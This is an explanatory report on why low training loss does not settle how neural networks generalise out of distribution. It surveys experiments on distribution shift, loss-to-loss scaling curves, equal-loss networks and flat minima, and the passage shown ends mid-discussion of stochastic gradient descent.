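# What determines out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks beyond training loss

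## What is out-of-distribution generalisation, and why does training loss leave it open?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained machine-learning model to do well on data that differ systematically from its training data. This report is about neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a prediction. A network can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network makes predictions on a large collection of examples, and a formula scores how bad each prediction is. An optimisation procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. The average score over the training examples is the training loss.

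People then use the trained network on inputs that were not in any collected dataset. Researchers disagree about how much a low training loss implies about performance on those inputs, and the disagreement starts with what the loss measures.

### What the loss measures

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it for sequences of T + 1 tokens as

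L(θ) = −E[ (1/T) Σₙ log q(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, q for the model's probabilities, and the sum runs over positions n from 1 to T. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the correct token a probability of one half pays 1 bit; at one eighth it pays 3 bits.

Validation loss is the average loss on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A network that has memorised its training examples has a low training loss and a much higher validation loss. When a network trains on each example only once, every new batch is effectively held out, so the two losses are nearly equal. What follows therefore sets aside the gap between them, which is the classic concern in machine learning.

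Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because text is only partly predictable. If p is the true distribution of the data and q the model's, the expected loss, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss that comes from errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose two continuations of a sentence are equally likely and the model gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 1 bit and the model's expected loss is about 1.21 bits, so the divergence is 0.21 bits. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls this part excess entropy and links its decline to improvements in a model's abilities. The paper also notes that, in practice, we can't tell from the loss on a given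 word how much of it is entropy and how much is excess.

Losses on different corpora are hard to compare because each loss includes the entropy of its corpus. A model can have a lower loss on children's stories than on encyclopaedia articles just because the stories are more predictable. On a single corpus, the entropy is constant, at least for models that see the same amount of preceding text, so any difference in expected loss between two models is a difference in divergence.

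### Distributions and how they shift

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. A model's accuracy can be much lower on OOD data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites an image classifier with 98% accuracy on new images from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on, and 82% on images from another dataset, STL.

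A dataset of inputs x and correct outputs y has a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and either factor can change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, uses the standard name covariate shift for a change in the inputs alone. In a label shift, the same input has a different correct output. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A full shift changes both factors, which is common in language modelling because the outputs are made of the same text as the inputs.

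Researchers describe shifts by what is new in the test inputs, such as their style, their combination of familiar parts, or their length. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studies a change in style. It trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and then tests it on text in which some share of the words contain one typo each. As an example of a new combination, Conklin's *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) mentions vision models that have trouble identifying a horse on anything other than grass, because the horses in their training pictures so often stood in pastures. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) studies longer inputs. Its networks learn to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are then tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits, with credit only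 if the whole answer is correct.

The task itself can also be new. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies networks that must infer a task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Each task is a linear relationship. The training tasks come from one region of the space of such relationships, and the test tasks come from outside it.

These cases are clear-cut, but for a large language model it is often unclear whether a test is out-of-distribution at all, because the model's training corpus may be undisclosed or too big to search thoroughly. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift that nobody has checked an "assumed shift". Much of the clean evidence on out-of-distribution generalisation therefore comes from small networks and purpose-built data, and applying those results to large models requires a further argument.

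### Four ways to measure it

The most direct measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers the model gives on a new task with no further training. A few-shot test is the same except that the input begins with some worked examples. Another measure is the model's loss on a different corpus, which requires no task but averages over every token, including the many that have little to do with the ability being tested.

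The remaining two methods add some training. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights on data for the new task, usually changing all of them. A linear probe leaves the network frozen and trains a single linear layer on its internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information it was trained to extract in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

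These measures can rank the same models differently. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SmolLM-360M, a small open language model, on addition with the digits written in reverse order. Its zero-shot accuracy was close to zero. But when they fine-tuned snapshots from different points in its pretraining, the later snapshots generalised better to sums longer than those in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining had evidently given the model something useful that the zero-shot test didn't detect.

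Fine-tuning can also hide how well a network's pretrained features generalise. Kumar and colleagues compared it with linear probing on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy in distribution (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy OOD (59% versus 66%). Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the network's internal features mainly for inputs resembling the fine-tuning data. The new output layer adapts to those changes and then misclassifies unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less. This happens when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. In milder cases, fine-tuning can be more accurate both in distribution and OOD.

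*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) separates three of these measures within the same models. The experiment took relations that language models had already learned, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that every European place became "crab". Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned each model on some places and tested it on others, for example training it to answer "crab" for Paris and then checking whether it also answered "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations in each of eleven models, the accuracy of a linear probe before fine-tuning correlated with success on held-out items at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to recall the original facts correlated with that success at only 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore recall two relations equally well but generalise better after fine-tuning on one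 than on the other.

Lower loss can even predict worse performance after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tried to predict which of each pair would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was right in 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance, whereas the best few-shot score was right in about 70% to 77%. This is weaker evidence against loss than it looks, because the variants had different pretraining objectives, some of which involved filling in gaps, and left-to-right perplexity doesn't compare such models fairly.

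### Two features that always agree

A toy problem shows why training loss can leave OOD behaviour open. Suppose a network must sort objects into classes A and B. In the training data, every object in class A is round and red, and every one in class B is square and blue. A rule that uses only shape has zero loss, and so does a rule that uses only colour. But the two rules disagree on a red square, which the shape rule puts in B and the colour rule puts in A. If the person who collected the data meant the classes to be defined by shape, the colour rule gets every red square and every blue circle wrong.

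More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would validation data, since the two features agree there as well.

The same thing happens with adjustable weights. Suppose round and red are coded as +1, and square and blue as −1. The model computes a score s = w₁ · shape + w₂ · colour and converts it into a probability of class A with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss on every training example is ln(1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂)), which depends only on the sum of the weights, but the score for a red square is w₂ − w₁.

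| Weights (shape, colour) | Training loss | Probability that a red square is in class A |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 0.50 |

Shape and colour coincide on every training example, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Training determines their sum but leaves the difference w₂ − w₁ at its initial value, so the model's output on red squares depends on the initial weights.

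Something other than training loss leads deep networks to favour some rules over others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well. After training, a linear probe could decode colour almost perfectly from the network's activations, but shape much less well. The network favoured the feature that was already easiest to decode before training.

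### Loss constrains a function only where there is data

The divergence term in the loss gives the general version of the point. Written out, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

and the factor p(x) in front weights every term by how often x occurs in the data. For a classifier, an input that never occurs contributes nothing, whatever the network would do with it. For a language model there is a small twist. A model with zero divergence would never itself produce a passage that the data rule out, but if a user types such a passage, the loss has placed no constraint on what the model predicts next.

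Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that in-distribution performance cannot be used to select a model for OOD use without further assumptions. The problem also arises beyond toy cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally strong held-out performance can behave very differently in deployment.

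Rare data constrain the function only weakly. Suppose one training object in 10,000 is a red square or a blue circle, labelled by shape. The weights (0, 4) in the table give the wrong answer on every one of these objects, but their average loss is only about 0.0004 higher than that of the weights (4, 0), a difference that is easy to overlook in a loss curve.

The argument proves that functions with low loss and bad OOD behaviour exist, but not that training finds them. Networks use the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so what they learn from familiar inputs affects how they handle unfamiliar ones, often for the better. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think that low loss is nearly enough in practice, because the bad solutions rarely turn up with broad enough data and ordinary training methods. Only experiments can settle whether this is true.

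### Inside a transformer

Some of those experiments look inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position and update it layer by layer. The running vector is the residual stream. In the simplified form given by *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one layer does the following at position t:

r_new(t) = r(t) + Attn(r)(t) + MLP(r(t))

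The attention term copies information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each of which computes how strongly the current position should draw on each position available to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so a head in an early layer can affect a component many layers later.

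A circuit is a small set of these components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a sparse subgraph of the network responsible for a given behaviour. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* requires that the variables in the circuit suffice to reproduce the behaviour under specified interventions. A common intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and observe what the network can no longer do.

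### Predictors, causes and where a property belongs

A measurement that predicts OOD performance may not be what causes it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show this in a setting much like the round red objects. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either followed both of two rules or broke both. The first rule required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second required them to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The OOD test used strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but don't nest properly.

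Networks with attention heads that tracked violations of nesting on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule on the OOD test. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule. Strengthening those types to improve generalisation would have made it worse. Showing that a property causes OOD generalisation, rather than just predicting it, requires changing that property while holding the rest fixed and measuring whether OOD performance changes.

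The same experiment shows why it matters whether a property belongs to the data, the training procedure or, like a circuit, one finished network. Entropy is a property of the data, and epiplexity, a measure of how much learnable structure a dataset contains, is also meant to describe the data, relative to a given amount of computation. Neither can explain why two networks trained on the same strings learned different rules. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) belong to the procedure, and they affected the outcome. No one-layer network learned nesting, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer ones. Yet the random seed also made a difference among the deeper networks, so the procedure influenced the probability of each rule but did not determine which one a network learned.

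Hupkes and colleagues make a related distinction between testing a model instance and testing a training procedure. A released language model is one of many that its training procedure could have produced, so its score on a new task is evidence about that model. Supporting a claim about the procedure requires training many models with everything but the procedure held fixed.

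## How well does low loss predict performance on new data?

According to the low-loss account, two networks that are trained on the same data and reach the same loss will do about equally well on new data, whatever their size or architecture. If so, lowering the loss should reliably improve performance on both familiar and new data. The best evidence for this account comes from studies that train hundreds or thousands of models and plot each one's performance on new data against its performance on familiar data.

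### Accuracy on the line

When researchers collected new versions of the test sets for standard image benchmarks, models did worse on the new images, but by a predictable amount. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern across many kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on a different distribution against its accuracy on the training distribution. For most pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

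The models ranged from vision transformers to much older methods such as nearest neighbours. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a re-collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). On STL, where the classifier mentioned earlier fell from 98% to 82%, R² was still 0.995, so a large drop in accuracy can be predictable. R² was 0.984 on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's hyperparameters, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it.

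The line is straight only on a stretched scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a fraction a of a standard normal distribution lies. Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift brings the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ and also displaces the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction,

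Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

and the error in the approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old data has about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% has about 94.8%. The proof requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift. A test set of red squares and blue circles breaks this condition for a network that has learned to sort by colour, because the shift reverses exactly the feature that the network relies on.

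The linear trend also fails on some real data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from the new one. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

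Extra training data sometimes moved the line. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, fell on a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. On the satellite images, pretrained networks were more accurate but stayed on the same line.

### Loss thresholds for abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

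Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed defining emergent abilities by pretraining loss rather than model size. They compared transformers that differed in size and amount of training text but shared the same corpus, tokenizer (the procedure that divides text into tokens) and architecture. Models with equal pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of downstream tasks. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, whether the performance measure was continuous or all-or-nothing. On this view, a small model trained for longer can have the same abilities as a large model trained for less time, provided their losses match.

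Later work complicates the idea of one threshold per ability. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several interleaved number sequences, each marked by a label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume the right sequence. The models learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier in training than they learned to restart it from the label alone. They found a similar gap in checkpoints (saved snapshots from training) of OLMo, an open language model, which learned to produce the second token of an answer on a translation task well before the first. A test that requires the whole answer would show a single threshold, set by whichever part the model learns last.

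Even when models with the same loss perform equally well on a task, performance may not improve steadily as loss falls. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of downstream tasks scale reliably. In their own experiments, models with the same loss performed alike, but performance on a task sometimes varied irregularly with loss, or even got worse over part of the range as loss fell.

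### The shifted power law

Accuracy can hide gradual progress, because a multiple-choice answer counts as wrong until the correct option overtakes all the others. Later studies therefore mostly compare losses. For a multiple-choice question, the test loss is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question. A loss-to-loss curve plots a model's loss on one dataset, y, against its loss on another, x, over many checkpoints or many separately trained models. A shifted power law describes most of these curves well:

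L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x is the lowest loss on dataset x that models trained on this kind of data could reach with unlimited size and data, so L_x − E_x is the part of the loss that larger models and more data could remove. K sets how much loss on y corresponds to a given removable loss on x, and κ sets how the curve bends.

E_y is the loss on y that remains when the removable loss on x reaches zero. It depends on the models' training data as well as the entropy of y. A perfect model of English prose would still predict computer code badly, so its E_y on code would be well above the entropy of code.

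The following numbers are purely illustrative, with E_x = 2.0, E_y = 2.5 and K = 1.

| Loss on x | Loss on y if κ = 0.5 | Loss on y if κ = 1 | Loss on y if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2.6 | 3.27 | 3.10 | 2.86 |
| 2.2 | 2.95 | 2.70 | 2.54 |

The loss on x falls by the same amount from each row to the next. With κ = 1, the loss on y falls equally in both steps. With κ = 0.5, it falls more in the second step than in the first, and with κ = 2 it falls much less. In every column the loss on y stays above 2.5, however long training continues.

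### Predicting across datasets

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested this formula on 528 language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, training 88 on each of six datasets, which included general web text, mathematical text and code. They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using about 20 times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the curves. The curves generally predicted the larger models' losses.

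They fitted three kinds of curve. The first relates the training losses of two models with the same size and number of training tokens but different training data. These curves were nearly straight, with κ between 0.88 and 1.13. The second relates two models' losses on the same test. The third relates a single model's training loss to its loss on other data, so it is the most relevant to OOD generalisation.

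For models trained on English web text and tested on code, this third kind of curve flattened out, so once a model was good at English, further improvement in English helped less and less with code. On most multiple-choice tests, the curve bent the other way. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational content, κ was 0.36 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so the returns grew as training loss fell. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training data, which models fit only when they are larger or further into training.

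These test losses fell smoothly, without the thresholds that appear in accuracy. This suggests that some thresholds come from how performance is scored, though Du and colleagues had also found thresholds with continuous measures.

The lowest loss that models could reach on new data depended on their training data. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation of a passage, this minimum (E_y) was estimated at 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on code. If the fits are right, the models trained on code could not close that gap however far their loss on code fell.

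The estimated floors, meaning the lowest possible losses, are the weakest part of the fits because they describe models that nobody can train. The estimate for ARC-Easy was 0.07, which would mean predicting every correct answer almost perfectly. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves of loss against model size and data to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, and their estimates of the floor varied widely between samples.

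Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained eight small models on a new dataset and used them, together with existing models trained on FineWeb-Edu, to predict the test loss of a much larger model trained on the new dataset. The best prediction method had an average error of 1.2% on HellaSwag but 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

In the same models, the relation between training loss and the error rate on a task differed from one training dataset to another, but the relation between task loss (the loss on the correct answers) and the error rate was roughly the same for all of them. The choice of training data therefore seems to affect mainly how training loss converts into task loss, and much less how task loss converts into the error rate.

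### What moves the curve

All 528 models shared one architecture and one training recipe, so comparing them couldn't reveal whether either affects the curve. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test changes to the training setup one at a time. If a change affects only how quickly the loss falls, the new checkpoints lie on the old curve, but if it alters the relationship between loss on one dataset and loss on another, they form a new curve.

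Mayilvahanan and colleagues used Llama, a transformer, trained on FineWeb-Edu as their baseline. They compared it with Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a compressed state along the text. They also compared FineWeb-Edu with C4, a broad collection of web pages, and The Pile, a mixture of sources that includes books, papers and code, with the copyrighted parts removed. They varied the tokenizer, the network's width and depth, the amount of preceding text it could use, and the optimiser settings. They also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters. They tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks without fine-tuning.

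Only changing the data moved the curve substantially. The size of each effect is the area between the fitted curves over a range of 2 bits per byte of text. Changing the data gave an area of 0.22, an average gap of about 0.11 bits per byte. Changing the tokenizer gave 0.01, and changing the architecture, model size, context length or optimiser settings gave 0.02 each.

They also directly compared Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. The validation column below averages five general text corpora, and the last column averages five of the benchmarks.

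| Training data | Architecture | Validation loss | ARC-Easy loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

When trained on the same data, the two architectures have similar average test losses, but they match less closely on single tasks. The two FineWeb-Edu models both have a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that corpus, yet they differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy. Averaging over many tasks therefore makes validation loss look like a somewhat more exact predictor than it is. Validation loss is also a poor guide across models trained on different data. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest validation loss, but their test losses are far higher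 than those of the models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Some public models trained on the same data, with the same architecture, lay noticeably off the expected curves. These models use weight tying, which means the same weights convert tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token predictions at the output. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who kept the two sets of weights separate in the models they trained, suggest weight tying as a possible cause but didn't test it.

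The range of optimisers was also narrow, covering two learning-rate schedules, two learning rates and two values of weight decay. Runs with the older Adam optimiser mostly failed to converge, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out. The result supports the claim that choosing among ordinary settings makes little difference to the curve, but it provides little evidence about more unusual training methods. In some cases, a model with lower loss transfers worse.

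### Repeated and paraphrased text

Good training text is limited, so developers increasingly reuse it. It was unclear whether a model trained many times on the same documents performs as well on new data as a model that reaches the same loss on fresh text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained some models on a fixed set of documents for up to 64 passes. They trained others on the documents along with paraphrases that another language model wrote as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables. All the documents came from one corpus, Dolma-3.

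Qin and colleagues plotted downstream performance against validation loss on Dolma-3 documents. They used validation loss rather than training loss because a model trained repeatedly on the same documents can memorise them. Runs of every size and both strategies fell on a single curve for average accuracy on five language tasks, and on another for loss on the correct answers to mathematics, trivia and programming problems. Each task also gave a single curve when plotted separately. They conclude that validation loss is a sufficient statistic for downstream ability, meaning that once we know it, knowing how the model was trained doesn't improve our prediction of that ability.

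The experiment extends the low-loss account to training text that changes in form, but the subject matter hardly changes because every paraphrase has a source document in the same corpus. By contrast, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on The Pile and on a version without duplicate documents followed slightly different curves. A likely reason is that repeating a whole corpus leaves each document's share of the data unchanged, while removing duplicates reduces the share of the most frequently copied text.

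Lourie and colleagues kept the training data fixed and randomly varied the architecture and training settings of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. Performance on each task followed a common trend against loss, including for two transformer designs that differ in where they normalise their activations. They conclude that loss can be used to compare designs, since a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding task performance with less compute. They limit this conclusion to models trained on the same data, because changing the data breaks the relationship between loss and performance.

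Even with suitable data, low loss may not predict performance on new data in every field. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) identifies settings in which pretraining loss alone does not predict results on chemistry tasks.

### What theory guarantees

Learning theory does offer a guarantee for new data, but a much weaker one than these curves suggest. The best-known version comes from Ben-David and colleagues. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on the source distribution, from which its training data came, and ε_T(h) its error rate on the target distribution. Then

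ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

The term λ, the best joint error, is the lowest total error on both distributions that any single classifier in the class under consideration can achieve. The term d(S, T) is a divergence between the two distributions. Two classifiers in the class may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d(S, T) is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers.

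The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the best joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most d(S, T) higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + d(S, T)

and the two errors of h* sum to λ.

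The round red objects are an example of a large shift. The shape rule and the colour rule agree on all the training data but disagree on every example in a test set of red squares and blue circles, so the divergence is 1. The shape rule is correct everywhere, so λ is 0. For any classifier with no training error, the bound on target error is therefore 1, which is the highest error possible. The colour rule has a target error of 1, so no tighter bound could hold for both rules given only their training error and these two distributions.

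Large neural networks make this problem worse because they can represent so many different functions. If any pattern distinguishes target inputs from source inputs, some pair of these functions will probably disagree on most of the target inputs and almost none of the source inputs. The best joint error can also be large. When the correct label for the same text differs between the datasets, as with "it doesn't run", no classifier that sees only the text can be right in both.

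As Miller and colleagues point out, such bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when they force it to be close to in-distribution accuracy. In the experiments, the two were often far apart, yet in-distribution accuracy still predicted OOD accuracy. Their model of Gaussian clouds shows how this can happen, but only for simple distributions and linear classifiers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived a simplified version of the relation between training losses in a linear model, but knew of no theory relating training loss to loss on other data. The case for the low-loss account is therefore almost entirely empirical and covers only the kinds of model and shift that people have tested.

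### Which property of the data?

Within that range, loss is a good predictor when the pretraining data stays fixed. Changing the corpus moves the curve, but the corpora in these experiments differ in many ways at once, including subject matter, style, the amount of duplication and the share of code, so we can't tell which differences are responsible.

Among the 420-million-parameter models of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the ranking of training datasets by loss depended on the benchmark, which a single scale of data quality can't explain. Models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on HellaSwag, at about 2.95, compared with about 3.02 for FineWeb-Edu and 3.25 for The Pile. But on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many academic subjects, the C4 models had the highest loss, at 5.04 and 5.33, while the FineWeb-Edu models had 2.14 and 2.24.

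One natural explanation is that educational web pages contain more of the material that exams cover. This would fit earlier work on CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions, where performance under distribution shift improved mainly because the training data was more diverse. But educational pages may also have more structure for a network to learn, or lead it to form more reusable circuits.

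## Can networks with the same loss perform differently on new tasks?

The models used to plot loss-to-loss curves have widely different losses, so loss accounts for most of the differences in their performance. Researchers test whether anything else matters by comparing networks with the same loss, or by looking for cases where the network with the higher loss performs better.

### A hundred versions of BERT

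In an early example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained to fill in hidden words in English text. They fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples.

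All 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate on held-out MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shallow shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swapped subject-object pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the models were applying the shortcut, and none had fully learned the grammar.

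The random seed seems to have determined which of two kinds of solution a model reached. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that handled these pairs relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of low loss in the space of possible weights, separated from its neighbours by a ridge of higher loss.

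McCoy and colleagues matched their 100 models on accuracy rather than loss, and models with equal accuracy can have different losses. The models also had the same pretraining, so the experiment doesn't test whether pretraining loss predicts transfer.

### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so we can't tell how close a model is to the lowest possible loss. They therefore generated their own text in three ways. A random grammar built each sentence as a tree of nested phrases. A hidden Markov model moved at random between hidden states, each with its own token probabilities. OPT, an existing language model, produced more realistic text.

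The networks learned to predict a hidden token from the rest of the sentence. Liu and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities for this task, and therefore the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for OPT. Networks that reach this minimum all give the true probabilities, so their outputs on this data are the same. Liu and colleagues call this the saturation regime.

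They then tested how well the networks transferred to new tasks, mostly with linear probes. The grammar tasks were to identify the type of phrase at a given place in the tree. They found three ways to change transfer performance while leaving pretraining loss almost the same.

Accuracy on the new tasks kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger networks also had higher probe accuracy at nearly equal loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT data. Some of this gain may come from the probe itself, since a wider network gives it more activations to use.

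For the remaining, adversarial method, Liu and colleagues added a training objective meant to make the network transfer badly while keeping its pretraining loss low. They also considered a look-up table, an imaginary network that internally represents a sentence as just the list of correct probabilities. They could calculate those probabilities and train a probe on them without building the network.

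| Network, on grammar data | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. The phrase types are evidently easier to read from an ordinary transformer's activations than from the correct probabilities. The adversarial network had 235 million parameters but did worse on task B than an ordinary network with 9 million.

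Networks can give the same answers and still differ internally, and these differences can affect how well they perform a new task when someone trains a new output layer on their activations. This ambiguity differs from the one in the example of the round red objects, where two rules with equal loss gave different answers on new objects.

The adversarial network and the look-up table prove that low loss doesn't guarantee good transfer, but ordinary pretraining wouldn't produce either one, so the results on training time and model size are more relevant to practice. Liu and colleagues note that most of their tests kept the inputs in distribution and changed only the task. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence about new tasks but much weaker evidence about new kinds of input.

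### Flat and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues explain their results by flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A model with two weights shows the idea. Suppose it predicts u · w · x, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. Its loss is

L = ½(uw − 1)²

and any pair of weights whose product is 1 has zero loss. These pairs form a curve, like the floor of a valley. At u = 1 and w = 1, increasing u by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.005. At u = 0.1 and w = 10, the same change raises it to 0.5, which is 100 times as much. The valley is much narrower there.

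In a large network, the curvature of the loss is described by the Hessian, H, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. If random noise with variance σ² disturbs every weight independently at a minimum, the loss rises on average by about

(σ²/2) · Tr(H)

so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. In the example, the trace on the valley floor is u² + w², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

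### Why training drifts towards flat minima

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss at each step from a small random batch of examples. When it reaches a minimum, the average slope is zero, but the slope for any one batch usually isn't, because text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model gives the token that occurs a probability below 1, and the update pushes that probability up. The next batch pushes the weights in a different direction, so they keep jittering.

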